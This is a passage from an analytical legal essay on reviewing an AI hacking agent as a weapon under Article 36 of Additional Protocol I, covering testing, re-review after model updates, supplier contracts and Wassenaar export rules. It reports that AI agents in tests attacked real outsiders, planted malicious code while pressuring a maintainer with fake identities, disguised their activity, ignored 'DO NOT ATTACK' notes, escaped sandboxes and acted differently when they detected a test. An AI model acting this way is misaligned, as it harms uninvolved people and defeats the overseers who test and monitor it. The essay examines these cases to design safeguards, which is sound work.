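The description of its use has to be just as specific. "Disrupt enemy logistics" could mean delaying messages for an hour or setting fire to a fuel depot. Reviewers could work with a description such as "wipe the convoy schedules on servers that the enemy's logistics command runs on its own premises, and leave everything else working." It would also state who else uses the network and which decisions the agent may take without asking.

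A missile's makers narrow down its purpose before it is reviewed, but a general model's makers do not. In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja recommend a "functional approach", which they take from the lawyer Damian Copeland. Under this approach, reviewers list what a capability does, work out which of those functions international law regulates, and check whether the capability can comply. The logistics agent searches a network, chooses servers, writes exploits, deletes files and decides when it has finished. Each of these functions can go wrong in its own way, so each needs its own evidence.

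If an agent regularly strays from its task in tests, that behavior is part of its expected use, and the ministry cannot dismiss it as someone else's misuse. Vestner and Borgesano, also writing for the Lieber Institute, want states to take more care with systems that learn, because nobody can fully predict what those systems will learn.

### Bans on particular weapons

According to Vestner and Borgesano, no treaty or customary rule bans cyber weapons or AI systems as such. The search for specific prohibitions is therefore short, though some older bans could still apply to what an agent does.

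One example is the law on booby traps, devices made to kill or injure someone who does something apparently safe. Vestner and Borgesano think a cyber tool could fall under it if a harmless act sets it off. If the agent altered a depot's control system so that the pumps exploded when a technician logged in, the reviewers would have to apply the restrictions on booby traps. Code that wiped the schedules at the same login would not count, because it isn't designed to hurt anyone. Vestner and Borgesano would also apply the restrictions on a weapon, such as a remotely operated minefield, to tools that take control of it.

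Reviewers should also examine how the model deceives people, because intruders often get their first password by pretending to be someone else. Ordinary tricks are lawful in war, so an agent may pose as a tyre supplier. But Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status, and it forbids misusing the red cross emblem. An agent that posed as a hospital or a relief organisation would come close to breaking these rules, so the reviewers should find out what identities it tends to invent.

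### Suffering, aim and environmental damage

The ban on unnecessary suffering protects soldiers from weapons that injure them more cruelly than any military purpose requires. Wiping schedules injures nobody, but if the ministry also wanted to be able to overheat the depot's pumps, the reviewers would have to consider the soldiers on duty there. A fuel fire started this way is probably no worse in law than one started by a bomb. Buchan uses incendiary weapons to show how the rule can restrict a weapon without banning it. Because the rule matters only when people are the target, a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against empty buildings and vehicles.

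A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Vestner and Borgesano give the example of a cyber tool that attacks everyone who visits a website, soldier or not. The logistics agent is easier to direct, because its operators can give it a list of addresses. It may not always keep to the list, but artillery is lawful even though shells sometimes miss. The comparison with artillery is limited, though, because an agent that has picked the wrong network may attack it skilfully for hours, while a stray shell lands only once.

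Limiting the effects could be harder. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder hides malicious code in software that the target is likely to install. If the agent planted code in a public software project to reach the logistics command, every business that installed the project would also receive the code. The operation might still be lawful if the code checked which machine it was on and did nothing on civilian ones, but code that wiped every machine it reached would be indiscriminate. The reviewers therefore have to know whether the agent uses supply-chain attacks and, if so, whether it reliably includes the check.

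The Protocol also prohibits means and methods if their users intend or can expect them to harm the natural environment in a way that is widespread, long-term and severe. The damage must be all three, and many negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades. A spill at one fuel depot would rarely qualify. The reviewers should worry more if the depot's network connects to the controls of a refinery or a chemical plant, because an agent looking for a way into the depot's network might go through those controls.

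### Other law that binds the state

Outside IHL, the UN Charter's rules on the use of force matter if the agent might cause damage in a country that is not in the war. Vestner and Borgesano warn that disagreements about what counts as an attack in cyberspace could leave this part of a review inconclusive.

The human rights part of the review is likely to take longer. An agent searching for passwords will probably read the private messages of clerks and drivers, since people keep passwords in their email. Buchan lists several unsettled questions, including whether a state must respect the privacy of people outside its territory and whether soldiers have a right to privacy in wartime. For parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights has also set a strict eight-part test for mass surveillance. The reviewers need not settle all of this. They can tell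 commanders to limit how much the agent reads and how long it keeps what it copies.

Lawyers also disagree about the Martens Clause, a provision under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. If the clause is a rule in its own right, a weapon could fail a review because it offends public conscience. Buchan finds too little state practice to support that reading and uses the clause only to help interpret other rules. The dispute matters a great deal for a machine that decides by itself to kill people, but would hardly change the result of the review for an agent that deletes schedules.

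### Why targeting rules enter the review

The commander, who knows the situation at the time, is normally responsible for applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into dense woodland because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate, but probably not if she was crossing enemy territory and had intelligence that the enemy planned to attack from those trees. The lawyer who approved her rifle years earlier could not have known which situation she would face, and did not need to know.

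With the logistics agent, the commander may not know either. Suppose he orders it at ten in the evening to disable the network. By three in the morning it has found forty servers, some of which civilian haulage firms also use, and has selected six to wipe, none of which a human has considered. If the agent is bad at telling a military database from a haulage firm's, someone has to find this out before the operation. For this reason, Vestner and Borgesano would include the targeting rules in the legal review when an AI system makes targeting assessments by itself.

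The reviewers decide whether the agent, together with the people and controls around it, can comply with the law, not whether a particular attack is lawful. To assess distinction, they need to know how well the agent identifies a server's owner and purpose from the data available to it, such as file names, user accounts and network traffic. An agent that treats every machine on a military network as military will make mistakes wherever contractors share the network.

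Proportionality is harder to delegate to an agent because it requires a comparison with the military advantage. An agent might estimate how many civilian booking records it would destroy, but the commander has to supply the value of stopping tomorrow's convoys, which may change overnight. The ministry can avoid the problem by having the commander make the comparison in advance for a fixed set of servers, or by making the agent stop for the commander's decision.

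Precautions include calling off an attack that is going wrong, so either a person must be able to notice the problem and stop the agent in time, or the agent must reliably stop itself.

The review should cover more than the nature of the weapon. The commander who launches the agent remains responsible for the attack, but his decision depends on knowing what the agent will do hours later, and he gets most of that knowledge from the review. Buchan makes a similar point about Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. He thinks its reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful assessment before each strike. Reviewers of the logistics agent have a similar duty to warn commanders about shared servers.

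### The evidence reviewers need

Goussac and Liivoja write that a reviewer needs to understand a capability fully, which includes being able to foresee its effects in normal use. For the logistics agent, reviewers would therefore need results, including failures, from many runs of the exact configuration the ministry will use. They would want a log of every command, an account of what happened to neighbouring machines, and a measurement of how quickly the operators could stop a run.

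They would also want to see how the agent reacts when an enemy tries to fool it. Buchan mentions attackers who alter a school bus's appearance so that an AI system mistakes it for a military vehicle. On a network, the enemy could put a false label on a hospital's server, or hide instructions in a document the agent is likely to read. The second trick, called prompt injection, could make the agent attack a target the ministry never chose.

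The lawyers need to understand the engineers' answers, but they do not have to be engineers. Buchan doubts that a battlefield commander and his legal adviser would have either the expertise or the access to experts that a complex AI system requires. A specialist team should therefore do most of the legal review of the agent beforehand, even if an adviser in the field later checks a particular exploit.

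Much of this evidence is hard to get for a general model, partly because nobody can fully explain how it reaches a decision. An agent that spares every civilian server in testing may recognise civilian servers, or it may only be relying on similar names that those servers had on the test network. In Buchan's view, good results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

Many current models write out their reasoning as they work. Reviewers should read it, but they cannot assume it accurately records why the model acted. They also learn little by asking the model whether it would attack a hospital, because a good answer shows that the model can state the rule, which is weak evidence that it will follow the rule six hours into a difficult job.

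The open-ended range of uses also means that nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a general model's behaviour. The agent might behave differently depending on the language of the file names, the age of the operating system or one sentence in its instructions. Buchan, by contrast, imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that identifies civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, and much less accurately otherwise. Its reviewers can give commanders a checklist of those conditions.

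Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, criticized the lack of robust methods for evaluating how reliable such models are. He also warned that they might develop subgoals that depart from the commander's intentions or break the law. Models have become far more capable since April 2025, when he wrote this, but his warning about subgoals still holds.

Test ranges are the natural place to look for such behaviour, though Vestner and Borgesano note that realistic ones are difficult to build. The ministry can copy only what its intelligence service knows about the enemy's network. An agent is most likely to do unexpected harm in the parts the service does not know about, such as a forgotten link to a civilian contractor. Even AISI's hardest range had no security team trying to stop the intruder.

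A test range can also be connected to real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A ministry that tests its agent carelessly could attack a third party's systems during the legal review.

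### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI had a more serious incident during its own testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of the 43 it made, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

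In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to a public software project, then creating fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

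AISI urges caution in interpreting these results. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had the suppliers' safeguards switched off, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description also implied that there was no permitted solution. AISI points out that the public does not get models in this configuration. But the ministry would probably also need the safeguards off, and its agent would need a connection to the enemy's network, so AISI's tests may resemble the ministry's operation more closely than they resemble ordinary use.

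AISI then replayed the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after the researchers added extensive evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked separately, the model often answered that the attack would harm a real person. In three of 25 runs, it attacked even though its working notes contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The notes were the model's summary of its earlier work, and a direct order from an operator might have had more effect. Even so, a reviewer should be reluctant to rely on written instructions alone.

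Mythos 5's errors also favoured one conclusion. It gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was real. They suspect that the model favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task. The same tendency would be dangerous in targeting. An agent that can reach the logistics servers only through a hospital's network might find reasons to classify the hospital as military, and an officer who reads its explanation might believe them.

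In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, did so in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in none. These differences are a good reason to review each model instead of approving "AI agents" as a class.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can score zero for several reasons. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might well attack where the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its task, which are better reasons. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests.

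Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found evidence in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how the choices changed. A legal reviewer needs that information because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer in the review than it is on an enemy's network.

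A model that believes the network is fake may also attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included claims that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. That seems right for a weapons review too, especially as a model may mistake a real network for a simulation. The ministry's reviewers should give a bad result more weight than a good one until they know how the agent behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test.

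### What a departure rate means

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less likely to leave a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in the company's controlled tests. For one set of tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security.

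Even a 3.1% rate can make a departure likely when an agent runs many times. If every run has the same chance *p* of a departure, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a departure in each run | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | About 27% | About 96% |
| 39% | About 99% | Almost certain |

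At a rate of 3.1% per run, the chance that the agent leaves its limits at least once reaches about one half after 22 runs. If that rate carried over, a ministry that sent copies of the agent against a hundred depots should expect some copies to leave their limits.

The rate Anthropic measured probably would not carry over to the ministry's use. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, which gave the models openings that a careful operator would close. Its scenarios were not a sample of military operations, and the ministry's instructions and tools would differ. Because Mythos 5.2 may recognise tests, the true rate could be higher than the measured one as well as lower.

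Real runs are not independent either. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a feature of the enemy's network that misleads one copy may mislead them all. The average number of departures might then be the same, but they would come in clusters. One run can also affect the next, as when agents in the AISI incident reused another agent's accounts.

The ministry can produce better figures by testing its own configuration. If the true departure rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would finish without a departure only about 5% of the time. Three hundred clean runs would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1% on that range, but no evidence about the rate on networks unlike it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $50,000, much less than most missile tests.

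The law sets no maximum error rate, so no figure of this kind decides the legal question. Departures range from reading a stray password file to shutting down a hospital, and reviewers could reasonably accept the first in 3% of runs but refuse the second at 0.3%. The answer also depends on the military advantage and the alternatives. An agent that sometimes damages a haulier's records may still be the least harmful option if the alternative is bombing an occupied depot, but it may be unacceptable if a human operator could do the same job without the damage.

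### Approving, restricting or rejecting the agent

The reviewers can approve the agent for its expected use, approve it with restrictions, or reject it. Goussac and Liivoja say that if the reviewers find the expected use unlawful, their finding should overrule any advice in favour of using the agent. Even if they find that use lawful, the minister can refuse the agent because it costs too much or the generals do not trust it.

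Under Australia's guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, reviewers can take the middle course of finding a weapon "generally lawful" and attaching considerations for its use. For the logistics agent, the conditions should address particular faults in the evidence.

| Condition | What it would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier outside the agent blocks every address that is not on an approved list | The agent could not attack outsiders directly or look for a route through their networks | Civilian data on an approved server |
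| An officer approves each destructive command | A human would make the proportionality judgement with current information | Delay, and approval based on a misleading explanation |
| The agent starts with no passwords or files beyond those it needs | It would have fewer chances to use the ministry's own resources without permission | Passwords that it finds on the enemy's network |
| The agent may not use code that spreads by itself or plant code in public software | Effects would be much less likely to reach uninvolved users | Enforcement, unless the barrier also blocks the public internet |
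| A separate team watches the agent's commands and can cut its connection | The ministry could call off an attack that was going wrong | Damage in the seconds before anyone reacts |
| The agent may not pose as medical or relief staff | It would stay away from the rules on protected status and emblems | Lawful deception that still harms civilians |
| The ministry uses it only on networks like those in the tests | The test results would remain relevant | Unknown features of the enemy's network |
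| The agent deletes private data it does not need and stops at a set time | Intrusion into civilians' privacy would be smaller | Whatever it must read to find its way |

The first condition is probably the most valuable, because it does not depend on the model's judgement. The barrier has to be a separate machine that the agent cannot reconfigure. An instruction telling the agent to stay on the list would be simpler, but the replay study is a reason not to trust one. The barrier would also make the agent less useful militarily, since it could no longer use the unexpected routes that make it effective.

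Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the officer sees only the agent's summary. The officer should have independent information about who owns the server and what it does. There should also be enough time to read it, because an officer who has to approve two hundred commands in an hour will approve nearly all of them.

The monitoring team has to work while the agent runs. In July, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Even an hour may be too long if an attack can wipe a server in seconds. The team should watch what the agent does and be suspicious of the reasons it gives, because a monitor that accepts a false claim that the target is simulated will let the attack continue.

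Buchan suggests broader restrictions for AI systems whose behaviour experts cannot adequately explain or predict. Reviewers could limit these systems to defence or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. A limit to defence would rule out the logistics operation. Direct human control would allow it, but would make the agent more like an assistant to a human hacker and much slower.

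If the necessary restrictions are technically impossible or do not work, Buchan thinks a reviewer may have to keep the system off the battlefield. Suppose the logistics command rents space on the same servers as a hospital, and the agent can reach the schedules only by choosing its own route through the data centre. An address list would not separate the command's systems from the hospital's, and an officer could not check each step in time. If tests also showed that the agent often damaged neighbouring systems, the reviewers should reject it for that network, even if they had already approved it for a closed military network.

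## Deciding when a changed model or a new exploit needs another review

Suppose the reviewers approve the logistics agent for a closed military network. A month later the supplier replaces the model inside it, and on its first night of operations the agent writes nine exploits that no lawyer has seen. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, which plainly includes anything the ministry has never had before, but it is less clear when something it already has becomes new again.

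### How much change makes a weapon new

The second edition of the Tallinn Manual calls for another review after "significant changes" to a cyber tool, but not after "minor changes". Vestner and Borgesano explain in their Lieber Institute article that a change is minor if it does not alter the tool's operational effects. They would apply the same standard to AI systems, though they admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

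Buchan quotes two cases for review from Lawand's guide for the ICRC. One is a weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", and the other is a weapon that has passed a review and is "subsequently modified". The second case sets no threshold for the modification, so read literally, it would require another review after someone corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. Britain's practice is to conduct a further review after any change in use or capability, which avoids that result because such a correction normally changes neither.

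Buchan himself asks, case by case, whether there has been a "material change". His example is AI software that passively defends a state's own networks. If the state modifies the software to strike back and pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks, the state must review it. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel needs no new review. He also thinks a state must review a weapon again when its own legal obligations change. If the ministry's country joined a treaty restricting autonomous cyber tools, its lawyers would have to re-examine an agent the ministry had used for years.

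The tests for whether a change requires another review give the same answer for large changes and differ mainly on small ones. But the size of an edit to an AI model is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Nobody can be sure what an agent will do differently after someone adds a sentence to its instructions, whereas an engineer can predict fairly well how a lighter drone will fly. The ministry will often have to test the model again before it can tell whether a change was minor.

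### For and against continuous review

Australia plans to go furthest by extending legal review of an autonomous weapon system across its whole life, including "during its in-service use", according to a defence department guide that Buchan quotes. Buchan denies that Article 36 requires continuous review.

The main argument for another review is that a system that learns can acquire behaviour that nobody saw in the original review. Vestner and Borgesano think changing cyber environments may also make repeated reviews necessary, even during active hostilities. For example, if the enemy moved its logistics network onto a hospital's servers, the agent's likely effects would change even if the ministry had not changed the agent.

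The wording of Article 36 supports Buchan's view. It lists study, development, acquisition and adoption, but not use, and it covers only new weapons, means or methods of warfare. Other rules already deal with the hospital case by requiring the commander to take precautions based on what he knows at the time of the attack.

The argument about learning is also weaker than it seems for many current models. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, accepted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot change on its own. An agent built on a static model can still change if it keeps notes from one run to the next, but the ministry can record those changes or wipe the notes between runs.

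Buchan's reading of the duty is better, but Australia's practice is safer for an AI agent. A workable arrangement is for engineers to keep testing the agent throughout its life and for lawyers to review it again when its configuration or test results fall outside what they approved. This works only if users know what the lawyers approved. Participants at an expert meeting that Buchan cites wanted users and their legal advisers to have this information, partly so they could tell whether they needed another review or only advice on the operation.

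### Five changes to the agent

Reviewers should presume that a new model version is a significant change until tests show otherwise, even when it arrives as a routine update from the supplier. According to the Northern District of California, to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. That change was an improvement, but the version number would have looked the same if the behavior had gotten worse. A new billing page, by contrast, is a minor change on any test.

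**Fine-tuning on military data.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. A ministry fine-tunes a model to change its behaviour, so the new version will nearly always need another review. Examples from captured military networks might help the agent recognise the enemy's servers. But if few of the examples came from civilian networks, the agent might also learn to mistake civilian servers for military ones. The lawyers would also have to reclassify the weights, which would no longer be an off-the-shelf product.

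Whether removing a safeguard calls for another review depends on which safeguard it is. The Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes what the model does, software that detects harmful activity and sometimes blocks it, and a usage policy that customers accept. If the supplier deletes a clause from the policy, the software stays the same, but the ministry may now plan a use that the lawyers never considered. If the supplier switches off the blocking software, the agent can do things that it could not do in the tests. If the supplier retrains the model not to refuse, the ministry has a new model. The second and third changes need another review unless the lawyers approved the agent in that condition.

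Adding a safeguard can matter just as much when deciding whether a model needs another review, because it can make the model refuse requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If an agent refused to continue halfway through an operation, it might leave a depot's pumps running with their alarms switched off.

**New tools or network access.** A new tool or connection changes the agent but not the model. The reviewers should ask whether the change lets the agent affect anything it could not affect before. A tool that converts time zones does not, but a connection to the depot's pump controls does, and so does open internet access for an agent they approved for forty listed addresses.

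In Buchan's example, defensive software is turned to offence by somebody modifying it. A general model may need only a new list of addresses, because finding flaws in the ministry's own servers takes much the same skill as finding them in the enemy's. Under all the tests, a move from defence to offence requires a review. For an agent that had only ever repaired the ministry's servers, this would be its first review, since it was not a weapon before.

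### Exploits written during the operation

Under the Tallinn definitions, an exploit that does damage is a means of warfare, and each one the agent writes is literally new to the state. A factory's ten-thousandth shell is also a new object, but nobody reviews it separately because it has the same design and effects as the others.

Exploits vary more than artillery shells do. Two exploits for the same warehouse server may differ only in the flaw they use, which matters little in law. But if one deletes a single database and the other copies itself to every machine it can reach, they need separate legal judgements. Under the Tallinn standard, an exploit is a minor variation if the lawyers have already considered its effects, how far it can spread and whether its operators can stop it.

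Germany observes that forces often make a cyber tool while they plan the operation. In the passage that the CCDCOE reproduces, it still treats the legal review and the duty of precaution as separate requirements, and wants planners to use the review's findings. Vestner and Borgesano recommend this model for AI systems. It works well when a human team writes an exploit a few days before using it, but the logistics agent may write its exploits during the attack, after planning has ended.

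One option is to review the agent once and treat the exploits it writes as part of its behavior. No other approach is fast enough to keep up with the agent. But the approval is only as reliable as the tests, and on an unfamiliar network the agent may write a kind of exploit that never appeared in them.

The lawyers could instead review classes of exploit. They might approve code that deletes files on a listed server and does not copy itself, prohibit code that spreads, and decide separately on anything that touches industrial controls. This approach has some legal basis. Buchan describes a method of warfare as a "structural" way of using a weapon, such as flooding servers with traffic, distinct from its users' particular tactics. The practical difficulty is sorting each exploit into its class. The agent should not do this itself, because it may choose whichever label lets it finish the task.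 A separate program can easily check the target's address, but it may first have to run the code on an isolated machine to find out whether the code spreads.

The third option is to rely on a legal adviser for each operation. Vestner and Borgesano think that reviews by military lawyers who advise commanders on specific operations may be enough for cyber tools, and most of the Tallinn experts accepted such advice in place of a formal review under the duty that binds all states. The adviser knows the target and the latest intelligence, but would have to judge unfamiliar code in the middle of the night. With thirty exploits to read, the adviser would be as rushed as an officer who approves every command.

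The ministry would do best to combine all three. Its lawyers would review the agent before the operation and approve it for named classes of exploit, and the agent would have to stop for the adviser to review anything else it needed. For example, it would wait if it could disable the network only by shutting off the cooling in the server room. A party to the Protocol could then fairly say that it had reviewed every kind of exploit before using it. The arrangement fails if the agent can ignore the order to wait, so the check has to be outside the agent, like the barrier that enforces the address list.

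### When the supplier can change the model

The ministry decides on most of these changes itself, but the supplier decides what the model will refuse to do and when to replace it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about this kind of control.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

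The Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism. The technical evidence was one-sided. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it.

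On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read both verbs neutrally and required no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade association of technology companies. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant subversion by deceit, and that a company openly enforcing its contract was not doing that.

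The two rulings can stand together because the statutes differ. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as saying it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

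Neither case was about weapons reviews, but the judges' disagreement over control is useful to a reviewer. Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points are right, because a supplier may have no power over the copy that the reviewers approved but a great deal over its replacement. The ministry also owes another review when that replacement arrives. The California court observed that the Pentagon had not explained in its file why its own tests would miss hidden biases in a new model. One possible reason is that some models detect tests and behave differently in them.

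AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. This is correct for a legal review, because a server that the agent leaves half wiped is in the same state whether the supplier acted from malice, caution or a billing error. But that risk does not justify a government labelling a supplier a security risk for stating its restrictions openly. A reviewer can plan around a known restriction much more easily than one discovered during an attack.

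### What a procurement contract can require

The ministry in the example is more exposed than the Pentagon was, because its model runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could replace the model overnight or suspend the account during the operation. The contract is the ministry's main protection against both.

| Contract term | What the reviewers gain | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier freezes the approved version, including any filters and any instructions that it adds itself | The agent that runs is the one they approved | Keep the model effective as the enemy's defences improve |
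| The supplier gives notice of changes and keeps the old version running until the ministry has finished its review | Time to test the new version | Delay an urgent security repair for long |
| Testers get access to the exact version, with safeguards set as they will be in use, and to the supplier's own failed tests | Evidence about the agent the ministry will really use | Stop the model from recognising a test |
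| The supplier may not suspend the service during an operation except by an agreed procedure | Less risk of an attack stopping halfway | Bind a supplier whose own government orders it to stop |
| The supplier installs a copy on computers that the ministry or its contractor controls | No overnight changes | Leave the weights' legal status alone, since the ministry now controls the file |

Exceptions to the usage policy also need settling in advance. A Pentagon official said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its prohibitions. Whatever the merits of the prohibitions, this arrangement could leave operators unsure what the agent may do until an attack is under way.

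An "any lawful use" clause does little to help reviewers. It removes limits from the contract but not the refusals that the supplier has trained into the model, and it doesn't settle which uses are lawful, which is the question the review must answer. *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) argues that safeguards built into a model protect human rights better than terms negotiated with a government, partly because it is hard to monitor what a state does in national security matters. Reviewers also have reason to prefer built-in safeguards because they can test them, which they can't do with a promise, but they must repeat the tests for every new version.

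Notice of changes may be the most valuable contract term for a hosted model, because the ministry could easily miss an unannounced change. Suppose the approved version strays outside its limits in 1% of runs, and each week the ministry checks it with 100 independent test runs and raises an alarm if three or more stray. If the supplier switches without notice to a version that strays in 3% of runs, the first week's check will miss the change about 42% of the time. If nothing has changed, the same check will raise a false alarm in about 8% of weeks. Larger batches would make the check more accurate, but the ministry might still use an unreviewed version for a week or more before it noticed.

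## Classifying a model under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Whatever the ministry's lawyers decide about the agent under IHL, the supplier's export counsel needs to know whether the company may send a model, or something made with it, to another country without a licence. The Wassenaar lists describe items by their features and by what their makers designed them for.

The lists cover a console that installs spyware on phones and reads the owners' messages, but it isn't a weapon under most definitions in IHL because it damages nothing. Conversely, a means of warfare can fall outside the lists' cyber entries. If the ministry plans to attack the enemy's servers with an ordinary disk-erasing program, the kind offices run before throwing old computers away, its intention makes the program a means of warfare under the Tallinn definition. The cyber entries still don't cover the program, because nobody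 designed or altered it for hacking or for war.

### The definition and the entries

The Arrangement keeps a Dual-Use List and a Munitions List. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines "intrusion software" as a program that avoids detection or breaks a defence, and that also takes data, changes data, or runs an outsider's instructions.

| Condition | Wording | What it means |
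|---|---|---|
| Hiding | "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" | The program slips past products such as antivirus software and firewalls |
| Breaking a defence | Specially designed or modified "to defeat 'protective countermeasures'" | It gets around techniques that keep code running safely, such as sandboxing |
| Taking or changing data | "extraction of data or information", or "modification of system or user data" | It copies messages, for example, or deletes schedules |
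| Running outside instructions | "modification of the standard execution path of a 'program' or process", to allow "execution of externally provided instructions" | It makes an ordinary program carry out the attacker's commands |

The target can be a computer or any other device that connects to a network, such as a phone or a smart meter. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost equipment.

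Motive is not part of the definition, so a security tester's exploit can meet it as easily as a criminal's. But much hostile activity does not meet it. If the logistics agent logs in with a stolen password and deletes the convoy schedules, it changes data, but it may not have used any program designed to avoid detection or defeat a defence. An exploit that breaks out of a sandbox to run the agent's commands, however, meets the definition.

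Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components that someone specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, to command and control it, or to deliver it. Entry 4.D.4 applies the same test to software. The entries cover these tools but not intrusion software itself. Without this limit, a journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone would be exporting a listed item.

The limit is harder to apply to a multi-stage attack. If an exploit breaks into a server and then installs a second program that hides there, the exploit is delivering intrusion software, and a strict official could classify it under 4.D.4.

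Entry 4.E.1.c covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software. On the lists, technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including training and advice as well as documents. A company may therefore be free to export a finished exploit but need a licence to teach a foreign customer how to write one.

Entry ML21.b.5 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers software "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations". Unlike 4.D.4, it has no exception for the exploit itself, so code that falls outside 4.D.4 can still be military software.

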